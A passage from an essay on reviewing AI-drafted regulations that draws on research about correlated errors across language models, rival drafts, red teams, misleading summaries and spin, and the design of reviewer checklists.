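Computer engineers had a similar idea for making software reliable, called N-version programming. Several teams separately write a program to the same specification, the computer runs all the versions, and the majority's answer counts. Knight and Leveson tested the idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and in 1984 the researchers ran a million tests on each program.

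Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others passed more than 99% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 127 tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

Students at both universities made the same mistakes, so a shared university education doesn't explain them. About half of the faults affected two or more programs. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is zero or 180 degrees, and more than one student allowed for only one of those cases. Knight and Leveson had already removed ambiguities from the specification, so they didn't blame it for the shared mistakes. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others and lead different people into the same mistake. They stressed that N-version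 programming could still be useful, though it was less reliable than the theory predicted.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. Of the 69 programs they commissioned, 48 passed the entry test. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of the million tests, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Programs written by different companies' systems in different programming languages often failed on exactly the same tests. Many of them used the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

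They also formed every possible trio of programs and had each trio vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio. Much of that improvement came from sound programs outvoting one terrible program, whose 10,469 failures make up more than half of the single-program total. But the worst trios still failed 419 times, presumably because their members shared the same fault.

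The same is probably true of regulations. A second draft protects well against one drafter's blunder but poorly against a mistake that the subject makes likely, because a confusing statute may well confuse both drafters.

### Two AI companies don't guarantee two opinions

Leaders can get rival drafts by asking two companies' AI systems, but both drafts may contain the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

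Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models, although they compared each one only with models from other developers. So as models improve, their drafts should contain fewer errors, but comparing two drafts may miss a larger share of them.

Those models are now old. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three newer ones, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, by having them pick the better of two answers in 400 cases. They were right 91 to 93% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56 (plausible range 0.42 to 0.68). In a wider group of six leading models, those from different companies shared errors about as much as Google's Gemini models did with one another.

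A correlation of 0.5 is therefore a reasonable guess for two drafts by leading AI systems, though choosing between two answers is a different task from writing a regulation. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar correlation, 0.59, for small models estimating quantities. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found 0.77 for three older models forecasting real events and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human forecasters. The 0.77 figure is probably too high for drafting, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecast is wrong in the same direction.

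*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. This is a good reason to list disagreements between drafts rather than take a vote. If one draft is right and the other wrong, a reviewer who looks up the point will find out which, no matter how many other models would have given the wrong answer.

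Models from different companies don't reliably make different kinds of errors. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that an AI auditor shared no fewer errors with an AI judge when it came from another model family. Pairing a model that often withheld a verdict with a more decisive one helped more, though the study tested only six arrangements.

A weaker second drafter might help expose errors, but it would also give the reviewer more disagreements to check. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.07 between leading models and small, freely downloadable ones. If a small model with that correlation wrote the rival draft and got 10% of the statements wrong instead of 2%, the comparison would expose about 15 of the first draft's 20 errors, compared with ten before. But the list would grow from 20 disagreements to 110, most of them the small model's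 own mistakes, and the reviewer would need five and a half hours to look them up.

A human drafter may be a better choice than a second AI system, although it's unclear how often humans and AI make the same drafting errors. Spiro compared forecasting errors across five subject areas and found that people's errors followed a similar pattern to the AI models' even before ChatGPT existed. Five areas are too few to prove much, but the models may well have learned some of their mistakes from human writing. A human drafter might also secretly use a chatbot, which would give the approver a second AI draft.

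Separate sources matter because two drafters who copy a fee from the same outdated schedule will both get it wrong, whether they are people or AIs. Likewise, if both had started from the other county's data center regulations, both could have included a zoning district that Kingsland doesn't have.

To measure how correlated the errors in its drafts are, a department has to check a sample of the statements on which the drafts agree as well as the list of disagreements, because shared errors never appear on that list. At a correlation of 0.5, a sample of 200 agreed statements should contain about two errors, which is too few to conclude much. Samples of that size from each of ten regulations would contain about 20 in total, compared with fewer than one if the errors were independent.

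### Devil's advocates

If a second draft is too much work, the approver can appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the proposal regardless of personal opinion. Dialectical inquiry goes further by having a second group build a complete alternative on opposite assumptions and then debate the first. If a backflow ordinance is based on the assumption that device owners should pay for inspections, a devil's advocate would attack the fee, while the second group might write an ordinance that funds inspections from general water charges. A rival draft is closer to dialectical inquiry, especially if the two drafters start from different assumptions.

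A devil's advocate takes less work than a rival draft, but she starts from the existing draft and so works within its framing. Because her colleagues know she is playing a part, they can hear her out, feel satisfied that they debated the draft, and approve it unchanged. Someone who really thinks the ordinance is a mistake will probably have studied the subject longer and will keep pressing after a weak answer. If such a person is already on staff, the approver should hear from her before assigning a devil's advocate.

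Real dissenters may keep quiet, particularly if they are junior. An AI system can raise objections with no career at risk, and *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) tried one as a devil's advocate in group discussions. A junior participant said it made them feel less isolated: "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". However, the effect on the groups' decisions was subtle, and another junior participant saw little point in the extra effort if the outcome would be the same.

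This is weak evidence that AI devil's advocates improve decisions. They might still be useful if they encouraged an official to mention an error she had already noticed, but a less isolated official won't necessarily speak up. A council could test this by comparing how many problems its staff raise with and without the AI critic.

The AI critic needs careful instructions. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) gives a version for groups choosing between applicants. The AI identifies the applicant the group favours, picks a rival, and argues for that rival in no more than 75 words, without making up facts. An official checking a draft regulation could tell the AI to pick one important choice in the draft and argue for the best alternative, citing only the sources she supplies.

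An AI critic told to argue against a draft will object to good provisions as readily as to bad ones. Many of its objections will therefore be groundless, and someone has to separate them from the valid ones. The critic may also share blind spots with the AI system that wrote the draft. An AI tool that searches the finished text for factual errors does a different job and needs separate testing.

### Red teams and Team B

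A red team attacks a plan the way a real opponent would. For Kingsland's data center ordinance, one member might have played a developer's lawyer looking for a way around the cooling requirement, and would have had good reason to notice that the city manager could approve alternatives to the required system. Another might have played a resident trying to overturn the ordinance, who would have looked for procedural faults as well as bad wording and might have asked about the public hearing before the council voted.

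An opponent with a specific aim knows better where to look in a long text than a reviewer told only to be careful, but she ignores whatever doesn't serve that aim. A developer's lawyer, for example, has no interest in an invented citation that doesn't harm her client. A red team therefore can't replace someone who checks the draft's statements against their sources.

A rival team's conclusions can also reflect the views its members already held, as the best-known case in American intelligence shows. In 1976 the CIA let a panel of outside experts, Team B, make its own assessment of Soviet strategic forces and intentions. The panel, led by the historian Richard Pipes, had access to the same secret evidence as the agency's analysts. Its members were known for taking a darker view of the Soviet Union than the agency did, and they reached more alarming conclusions. Some of these proved badly wrong.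 For example, the panel expected far more Backfire bombers than the Soviet Union built.

Team B challenged the CIA's assumptions, as a rival team should, but it brought strong assumptions of its own, and the direction of its errors was fairly predictable from its membership. A leader who split the difference between the two assessments would have moved towards the alarming one simply because of who sat on the panel, and a panel of optimists would have moved her the other way.

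George's requirement to cover the range of options is a partial remedy. If a ministry asks industry lawyers to attack a draft, it should also ask someone who wants a stricter rule. Neither should judge their own objections. A reviewer with no stake in the answer can check the factual objections, and the approver can decide the rest.

Team B is a single case, famous partly because it went wrong, so it is weak evidence of how often red teams help. The review of multiple advocacy can't be used to estimate a success rate either. There is little evidence that rival drafts and appointed critics improve official texts, and for AI-drafted texts it is mostly inferred from other tasks. A ministry that uses a red team could at least record how many of the team's objections led to a correction and how many were groundless. It should also record errors found after signature, because otherwise it will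 know what share of the objections were valid but not what share of the errors the red team caught.

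## Checking the summary and decision memo the approver will read

A red team's objection can change a decision only if the approver hears of it. She usually reads a summary of the draft or a decision memo, which sets out the choice, the main options and a recommendation in a page or two. Suppose the memo on the invented 200-page regulation has 1,000 words in 40 sentences, about 1% of the regulation's length. The minister will read only the memo, so if a sentence in it is wrong, she will base her decision on the error.

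An accurate memo can still mislead her if the regulation is faulty. In Kingsland, an accurate summary of the backflow ordinance would have repeated the $25 annual charge that the water superintendent later called an error, and the council would have had no reason to question it. A summary can also hide signs of a mistake. If the regulation sets one fee on page 40 and a different one on page 150, a careful reader of the whole text may notice, but a memo that gives only the first fee shows no conflict. Most errors never get into the memo. If each of its 40 sentences repeated one of the regulation's 1,000 checkable statements, the memo would contain, on average, fewer than one of the 20 errors.

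Checking the memo can't replace checking the regulation itself, but it takes much less time. At three minutes a sentence, comparing the whole memo with the regulation takes two hours, while looking up every statement the regulation makes takes 50.

### How a summary misleads

Suppose the regulation requires water suppliers to have their pipes inspected every year, and its 200 pages include the evidence and the results of a consultation. The memo could then go wrong in these ways:

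| Fault | In the 200 pages | In the memo |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped qualification | A supplier may postpone an inspection in an emergency if the ministry agrees in writing. | A supplier may postpone an inspection in an emergency. |
| Overgeneralised finding | Contamination fell in nine large towns during a one-year pilot. | Annual inspections reduce contamination. |
| Lost minority option | Of 60 suppliers, 52 favoured annual inspections. The other eight, all rural, wanted them every two years. | Suppliers favoured annual inspections. |
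| Altered emphasis | Ten pages cover the health benefits and ten cover the costs, which could close some small suppliers. | Six sentences cover the health benefits, and half a sentence mentions "some costs". |
| Unsupported recommendation | The evidence does not show whether annual inspections work better than two-yearly ones. | The minister should require annual inspections. |

The memo contains no invented citation or wrong figure, so a reviewer looking only for those would pass it. To catch other errors, she has to compare each sentence with the passage it came from. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), which tests ways of detecting errors in AI output, lists ten kinds of error in summaries of financial texts, including omitted qualifiers, overgeneralisation, wrong numbers and a missing "not".

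### How often AI summaries go wrong

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries that ten AI models wrote of scientific abstracts and articles. They counted a conclusion as broad if it dropped the limits on who or what the finding covered, put a past result in the present tense, or gave advice. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion, while 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them did, a difference of 45 percentage points. For the three worst models (ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3), the difference ranged from 26 to 73 points, depending on the model and the instructions.

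Some of these changes matter more than others. One abstract reported that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled young people's blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks at either of two weekly doses. LLaMA's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option", which would mislead a health minister. But the researchers also counted summaries that merely changed "was associated" to "is associated", so the share of seriously misleading summaries must be lower than their figures.

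They also found that a summary can turn a description into advice. One abstract mentioned "immediate implications for government communicators", and Claude 2's summary suggested that those communicators consider more formal designs. Among the older models, this happened in at most 5% of summaries. It may be more common in decision memos, because drafters usually ask the AI for a recommendation.

Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. The Claude models' summaries were not significantly broader than the originals, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet came close to a significant difference, with 40 broad conclusions compared with 20 in the abstracts.

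*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, is the largest test of AI answers about news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters rated 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to DW (2025), the journalists did not know which assistant had written each answer. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. Faulty sourcing was the most common, in 31% of answers, followed by inaccuracy in 20% and missing context in 14%.

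The 45% figure is probably too high for a memo, because the assistants had to find their own sources, while an AI system summarising a regulation is given the text. The figures for accuracy and context are more relevant. In the BBC's tests, the share of answers with a significant problem also fell from 51% to 37% between two rounds. However, *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości* (Markowska, 2026) reports that a Polish replication presented in January 2026 had similar results to the international study.

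More recent evaluations suggest that AI systems still make mistakes with long documents. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) measured how often models made up answers to questions about documents they had been given. With documents of 128,000 tokens, the best model did so 3.19% of the time. Only five of the 26 models stayed below 10% at that length, and none did at 200,000 tokens. At about three words to every four tokens, the 90,000-word regulation is about 120,000 tokens long, and adding a cost study or a set of consultation responses could easily bring the total above 200,000. The paper tested question answering rather than summarising, but both require a model to report what a long text contains.

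*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) used four automated methods to compare human and AI summaries. The methods split each summary into single claims and check them against outside sources. The human summaries scored higher, by 0.04 to 0.13 on average. Earlier studies had favoured AI summaries because they checked claims only against the document, which lowered the scores of human summaries that added true background. A memo should still be checked against the document alone, because the minister may well want the background but should know which sentences describe the text she is signing and which come from somewhere else.

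Minority views also get lost. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 AI models on summarising the opinions that 3,000 Americans had written on ten public questions. The summaries consistently under-represented minority positions. The researchers scored the summaries with a model they had trained on people's ratings, but its scores correlated only moderately with those ratings (about 0.48). General-purpose AI judges never exceeded 0.4, so asking a chatbot whether a memo is fair to the eight rural suppliers is a weak check.

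The figures on how often summaries change emphasis come from small, older models. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) found that summaries of news interviews and product reviews changed the overall tone of the original in about 22% of cases. About 6% gave noticeably more weight to the beginning of the original.

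In a 2024 trial at Australia's securities regulator, the Llama2-70B model summarised submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. ACS's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* reports that it did worse than people on every criterion. According to Riotact (2024), the reviewers, who did not know that AI had written any of the summaries, gave the human ones about twice the marks. The model is long obsolete, so the result is only of historical interest.

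### What slanted summaries do to readers

Medical abstracts resemble decision memos. *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* points out that clinicians and policymakers often rely on abstracts because reading the full text takes too long. Some authors use spin, making a treatment look better than the results justify.

Boutron and colleagues tested the effect of spin in a 2014 trial with 300 clinicians. Half read abstracts with spin, from cancer trials whose main result was not statistically significant, and half read the same abstracts rewritten without it. *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature* reports that the clinicians who read the spin rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial on a ten-point scale (plausible range 0.07 to 1.35). They also thought the trials less rigorous and were more interested in reading the full article, so they may have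 sensed that something was wrong, but a minister with no time to read further can't act on such a suspicion.

Spin swayed patients and carers more than it swayed clinicians. *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news* (Boutron, Haneef and colleagues, 2019) reports trials with 300 participants each. After reading news stories about pre-clinical studies, participants rated the chance that a treatment would help patients at 7.5 out of 10 with spin and 5.8 without it. For stories about early trials in people, the scores were 7.6 and 5.8. Both effects are more than twice the size of the one among clinicians, though the texts and questions differed. On most subjects, a minister's knowledge is closer to a patient's than to a clinician's.

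AI summaries can change opinions too. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results about disputed health topics, some with an AI summary that stressed either benefits or harms. Attitudes shifted towards the summary by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a small effect. Support for policies shifted significantly only when the summary stressed harms, and then by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Summaries that stressed benefits had more influence on people who knew less about the topic, but the researchers did not find this for summaries that stressed harms.

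All these studies measured opinions, and a minister's opinion could shift without changing what she signs. Only two of the 35 reports in the review of spin examined its effect on readers, and only one of those looked at actual decisions. A small shift in opinion matters most when the choice is close, as it is between inspecting every year and every two years.

### Writing and checking the memo

Someone other than the drafter should write the memo or at least check it. The evidence is indirect but fairly good. Authors who summarise their own disappointing results often slant them, which researchers call spin. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* looked at 93 trials whose main result was not significant and found spin in 48% of the abstracts' conclusions. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials*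 found it in 25 of 71 cancer trials. An official who has spent months on the regulation is in much the same position as those authors. Peters and Chin-Yee found that outside experts who summarised articles for a medical digest did not draw significantly broader conclusions than the articles themselves. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in AI summaries of the same articles as in the experts' summaries.

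If an AI system writes the first version of the memo, two techniques may help, though researchers tested them only on models that are now old. Peters and Chin-Yee found that setting the temperature, which controls how random the wording is, to zero cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%. Ordinary chat windows often don't offer this setting, but a department's technical staff can usually set it. To keep the summary from favouring the opening pages, Alessa and colleagues summarised the beginning, middle and end of a text separately, with equal space for each, and had good results.

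Each sentence of the memo should also cite the page it relies on. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) takes a similar approach. It treats AI errors as unavoidable and flags unsupported claims and omissions for a person to check. Page numbers help only if somebody opens the pages, and Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. *First Impressions* (2026) cites evidence that people who see an AI summary are less likely to click on the links below it.

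The reference may also be wrong. Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News* (2026) describes how Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal, got his news from seven chatbots for a month. Of the 311 links that led to a real article, only 142 matched the chatbot's summary. The minister's office should therefore name the person who will spend the two hours comparing the memo with the regulation. That person should strike out any sentence that the cited page doesn't support.

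Page references can't show what the memo leaves out, and AI systems are weak at noticing missing text. To help with this, leaders can require every memo to include the options that officials rejected, the reason for rejecting each one, and the strongest objection to the recommendation. If the approver commissioned rival drafts, the list of disagreements will supply some of these options. This requirement is based on reasoning rather than on a test of ministers' decisions, and it could fail if the memo's author picks a weak objection.

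For that reason, the objection should come from someone who holds it, preferably in that person's own words. *DOCKET* (2026) compared AI-written comments on proposed American regulations with comments that people had submitted. About 60% of the AI's points concerned procedure and only 0.8% drew on experience, while 16% of the people's points concerned procedure. If asked for the best objection to annual inspections, an AI system might well criticize the length of the consultation, whereas a rural supplier would explain that the inspections could put it out of business.

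### The two-reader comparison

The most direct way to check whether a memo misleads is to see what someone believes after reading it. One person reads only the memo and another reads the full text, then both answer the same questions in writing, without conferring. Someone else should write the questions beforehand, ideally after asking the minister what would change her mind. For the inspection rules, the questions might include who pays, how strong the evidence is, who objected and what they wanted instead.

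If the memo reader says the evidence for annual inspections is strong, but the other reader says it comes from nine large towns and a single year, the memo has probably overstated the evidence. If the memo reader can't say who objected, the memo has left something out. Two people can also understand the same text differently, so when their answers conflict, both should read the relevant pages before anyone rewrites the memo.

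Asking more questions makes the check more likely to find a fault. Suppose the decision depends on 30 points and the memo distorts or omits three of them. Ten questions drawn at random from those points will miss all three faults 28% of the time, and 20 questions will miss all three only 3% of the time. The memo takes about four minutes to read and the regulation takes more than six hours, but a reviewer who is reading the regulation anyway can answer the questions as she goes.

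The comparison is supported mainly by reasoning, though researchers use related methods. For *Classification and prevalence of spin in abstracts of non-randomized studies*, two trained researchers separately read the abstract and full text of each article, then settled their differences, consulting a third if necessary. That works for finding spin, but someone who knows the full text may fill gaps in a memo from memory without noticing them. Someone who has read only the memo, like the minister, can't fill gaps that way.

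A 2020 paper cited in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) proposes a similar method for software, which tests a summary's accuracy by asking and answering questions. Questions drawn from the summary itself can reveal its errors but not its omissions, which is another reason to write them before anyone reads the memo.

Both readers may miss an error in the regulation itself. Both would have reported Kingsland's $25 annual charge, so their answers would have matched. If the answers differ and nobody has time to rewrite the memo, the minister can read the full-text reader's answers instead.

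## Reviewing with a checklist or set questions

Someone still has to review the regulation itself, and departments often give that reviewer a form to fill in. It may list steps to confirm, such as "the council held a public hearing", or kinds of error to look for, such as invented citations. It may also ask questions the reviewer must answer before accepting the text, such as "Who decided on this fee, and why?" People call all of these checklists, but they serve different purposes, so a department can't assume that one kind will work because another has.

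### Lists of steps

The best-known list of steps is the World Health Organization's 19-item surgical checklist. *Surgical checklists* reports that the checklist reduced deaths in major surgery by 47% and complications by 36% in the original 2009 study by Haynes and colleagues.

In Ontario, Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared 109,341 patients treated before hospitals introduced a surgical checklist with 106,360 treated afterwards, according to *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*. Deaths fell by only 8.5%, which could have been chance, as *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* notes. With so many patients, the study would almost certainly have detected a fall anywhere near 47%.

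Both studies compared patients before and after hospitals adopted the checklist, so anything else that changed in those hospitals could have made it look better or worse than it was. Hospitals whose staff already took most of the 19 steps also had less to gain. Staff may not have used the list properly, either. *Surgical checklists* notes that some hospitals implemented it poorly, and a nurse can tick "patient's identity confirmed" without asking the patient's name.

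Better training doesn't seem to solve the problem by itself. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes a US study of 6,935 operations in which staff received team training, monitoring and coaching along with the checklist. The death rate was 0.9% before and 1.0% after, but infections following colorectal surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%.

A checklist works well for steps in lawmaking that either happened or didn't. Before the Kingsland council voted on data centers, a form with a space for the date of the public hearing would have raised the question of whether the hearing had taken place. But a tick beside "citations verified" doesn't prove that anyone checked them. The law firm in *Withers* had a written policy, and its lawyer still filed invented material. The form should require something the reviewer can supply only if she has done the work,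 such as the page where she found each cited rule.

### Lists of errors

Software engineers have compared several ways of finding faults in specifications, the documents that set out what a program must do. In *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections*, Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) let some graduate students search however they liked, gave others a checklist of fault types, and gave a third group "scenarios", each a procedure for finding one class of fault. The students with scenarios found the most faults, while those with the checklist did no better than those given neither.

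Porter and Votta later published a replication under the same title, using professional developers instead of students, and the reviewers with scenarios again did better. But Lanubile and Visaggio (1997), in *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques*, only partly reproduced the original results, and their reviewers did no better with scenarios than with the other methods. So there is some support for giving each reviewer one narrow thing to look for, and very little for giving everyone the same general checklist.

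Medical journals have tested whether lists help reviewers catch omissions. Published reports of trials often lack information that readers need, such as how many patients the researchers planned to recruit. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) describes two randomised trials of a simple remedy. For half the manuscripts, the journal emailed reviewers a list of ten important items that authors often report badly, with a brief explanation of each, and asked them to request whatever was missing. The researchers then counted how many of the ten items the published articles reported adequately.

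| Type of article | Articles published | With the reminder | Without it | Difference (plausible range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial results | 243 | 69.3% | 66.6% | 2.7 points (−2.6 to 8.0) |
| Trial plans | 178 | 46.1% | 45.6% | 0.5 points (−5.2 to 6.3) |

The reminder made no clear difference to either type of article. Reviewers may have ignored the email because they were unpaid and already busy. The researchers scored the final articles and not the reviewers' comments, so it is also possible that reviewers asked for the missing items and the authors didn't add them. Speich and colleagues cite another trial in which journals gave reviewers the definition of a study's main outcome from a public registry. The published articles agreed with the registry no more often than before.

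Adding an expert whose only job was to persistently check articles against the reporting guidelines worked much better. According to Speich and colleagues, two randomised trials found that this led to a strong improvement. The journal *Trials* now has editors who do this for trial plans, and Qureshi, Gough and Loudon (2022) describe what they have learned from it in *The SPIRIT Checklist*.

This should carry over fairly well to a ministry. The checker needs to know the list, have time for it, and be able to send the draft back, but she doesn't have to be a better judge of the regulation than the lawyer who reviews it. A ministry can also pay its reviewers, which removes one likely reason the reminders failed. Writing the list is harder. Medical researchers have spent decades agreeing on what a trial report must contain, and a regulation on water pipes needs its own list.

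A list can also distract a reviewer from errors that aren't on it. Suppose that 12 of the 20 errors in the invented regulation are of kinds on her list and eight are not. Without the list, she finds 60% of each, or 12 errors in all. With it, she still finds 12, but these are 80% of the listed kinds and only 30% of the others, because she stops looking once she has filled in the form. The approver may then trust the text more because the form is complete, although just as many errors remain. The trials by Speich and colleagues can't show whether this happens, because they scored only the items on the list.

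### Questions that need an answer

A cognitive forcing function is anything that interrupts a quick decision and makes a person think it through. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI made suggestions, some of them wrong. Some participants had to choose before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to click a button to see it, and others had to wait 30 seconds for it.

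These participants followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy hard thinking. Participants still followed some wrong suggestions, even where they would have chosen better without the AI. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so a department shouldn't drop a form just because its reviewers dislike it.

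None of the three designs asked participants about the AI's advice. Choosing first is the easiest to adapt, since a reviewer can write down what a regulation should contain before opening the draft.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) did test questions, and on work more like official drafting. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as tidying up the minutes of a city council meeting. For each task, participants saw a plan written by GPT-4o, now an old model, and a draft based on that plan. The researchers planted an error in three of the five plans, and the drafts repeated these errors. One plan had a wrong step, another lacked an essential step, and the third included irrelevant steps.

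Participants rated how ready each draft was to use. What they did next depended on their group:

- 45 people chose a step in the plan and identified what the AI had assumed, either from a list of options or in their own words.
- 50 people picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
- 59 people answered both kinds of question.
- 60 people answered neither and simply clicked "Proceed".

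Everyone then rated the draft again and wrote feedback on it. The researchers read the feedback to see whether each person had identified the planted error or, for a sound draft, had found nothing wrong.

People asked about assumptions accepted faulty drafts least often, and those asked what-if questions accepted them most often. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from the people who answered no questions, so this result doesn't show that asking about assumptions is better than asking nothing. The significant difference is also less certain than the test suggests, because the test seems to have treated 285 judgements from only 95 people as independent, and someone who reads carelessly will probably miss more than one error.

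Ghosh and colleagues also used a statistical model that allowed for repeated judgements by the same person and for differences between people and tasks. Its estimates point the other way:

| Questions asked | Rank for accuracy in the raw results | Accuracy according to the model | Accuracy if the model's coding is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 1st | 33% | 67% |
| Both | 2nd | 42% | 58% |
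| None | 3rd | 52% | 48% |
| What-if | 4th | 58% | 42% |

The paper calls the model consistent with the raw results, but the model's ranking is the opposite. Participants were also less accurate on the faulty drafts in the raw results but more accurate on them in the model. The most likely explanation is that someone coded right answers as wrong and wrong ones as right. If so, asking about assumptions raised accuracy from 48% to 67%. If the coding is correct, the same questions lowered it from 52% to 33%.

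The paper doesn't settle which it is. It also reports two tests of whether the assumptions group differed from the group with no questions, and one result is clearly significant while the other is far from significant. Until somebody rechecks the data, the study is a reason to try questions about assumptions but not to rely on them.

The researchers also watched 12 other people work with and without the questions, and these sessions suggest how the questions might help. Participants often went back to the source material, including some who had barely looked at it before. One said that a question about assumptions helped them see that the AI's plan favoured one stakeholder's perspective, although the task had not called for that. If a ministry reviewer noticed the same thing in a draft regulation, they would have found a decision that no official had made. Six of the 12 preferred the assumption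 questions overall, and four preferred the what-if questions, which some participants found tiring or disruptive.

Adding more questions may not help. In the experiment, people rated both kinds of question together as more helpful than either kind alone, but the combination didn't make them significantly more accurate. The longest draft was only 651 words, so a reviewer with 200 pages would have to decide where to ask the questions. The choices that cost people money or give someone a new power are a sensible place to start.

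### A one-page checklist

The sample checklist below is for the invented regulation that requires yearly inspections of water pipes, and the people named in it are also invented. Each item belongs to one named person, because a dedicated checker improved medical articles but a general reminder didn't. A tick isn't enough to complete an item. "Not checked" is an acceptable entry because the approver needs to know about gaps.

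Three items concern omissions. Helen Moss writes her list of necessary provisions before she reads the draft, so the AI's framing can't influence her. To do this, she needs to know the subject already. The last item is to search the draft without any list, to catch errors the form's author didn't think of.

| What to check | Who checks it | What to write down |
|---|---|---|
| Legal steps before signature | Peter Lunn, legal office | The law requiring each step, the date it took place, and where to find the record |
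| Citations and cross-references | Peter Lunn, legal office | Each one checked, the page or section he opened, and whether it supports the text |
| Fees, dates and distances | Joan Baird, finance | Every place each number appears, who chose it, and why; "no one" if nobody did |
| New powers | Peter Lunn, legal office | Who receives each power, who holds it now, and the law that allows the change |
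| **Omission:** necessary provisions | Helen Moss, water engineer | A list written before reading the draft, with a page number or "missing" beside each provision |
| **Omission:** rules dropped from the current regulation | Joan Baird, finance | Each dropped rule, and who decided to drop it |
| **Omission:** problems for people affected | Helen Moss, water engineer | The name of a rural supplier she asked, and what the supplier said was missing |
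| Assumptions behind yearly inspections | Mark Petrie, policy | The two most important assumptions, the evidence for each, and what would show it to be wrong |
| Anything else | Mark Petrie, policy | The chapters he read without using this list, and every problem he found |

A city as small as Kingsland may have only two people to share these jobs. It could drop some items, but the person who wrote the instructions for the AI shouldn't check for omissions, since she may have left the same things out of them.

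Reviewers could also ask a chatbot to fill in the form. The approver can make that harder by picking two or three entries and asking the person named in each to open the source and show her the passage. Before she signs, she should also read every entry marked "missing", "no one" or "not checked", because each is either a decision for her or work that someone still has to do.

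## Using AI critics to find errors

A reviewer who secretly has a chatbot fill in her form is misusing a tool that could help her if she used it openly. An AI critic here means a language model told to find and list mistakes in a finished text, rather than argue against it.

### How a critic works

The reviewer gives the critic the draft, instructions on what counts as an error and, ideally, the sources the draft relies on. A critic given Kingsland's code could have queried the "Heavy Industrial" district, which the code reportedly lacks. Without the code, it would have had to rely on what the model learned in training. That is sometimes enough. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) describes a critic with no search engine that noticed a research paper had overstated the size of a dataset a hundredfold. But a model is unlikely to have memorised a small city's zoning code.

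*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAIReview, a free critic for research papers. It splits a paper into passages and compares each one with its neighbours and with a running summary of everything before it. On a regulation, this could reveal that pages 40 and 150 set different fees. The critic returns a list of comments, each with a quotation from the text and an explanation of the problem.

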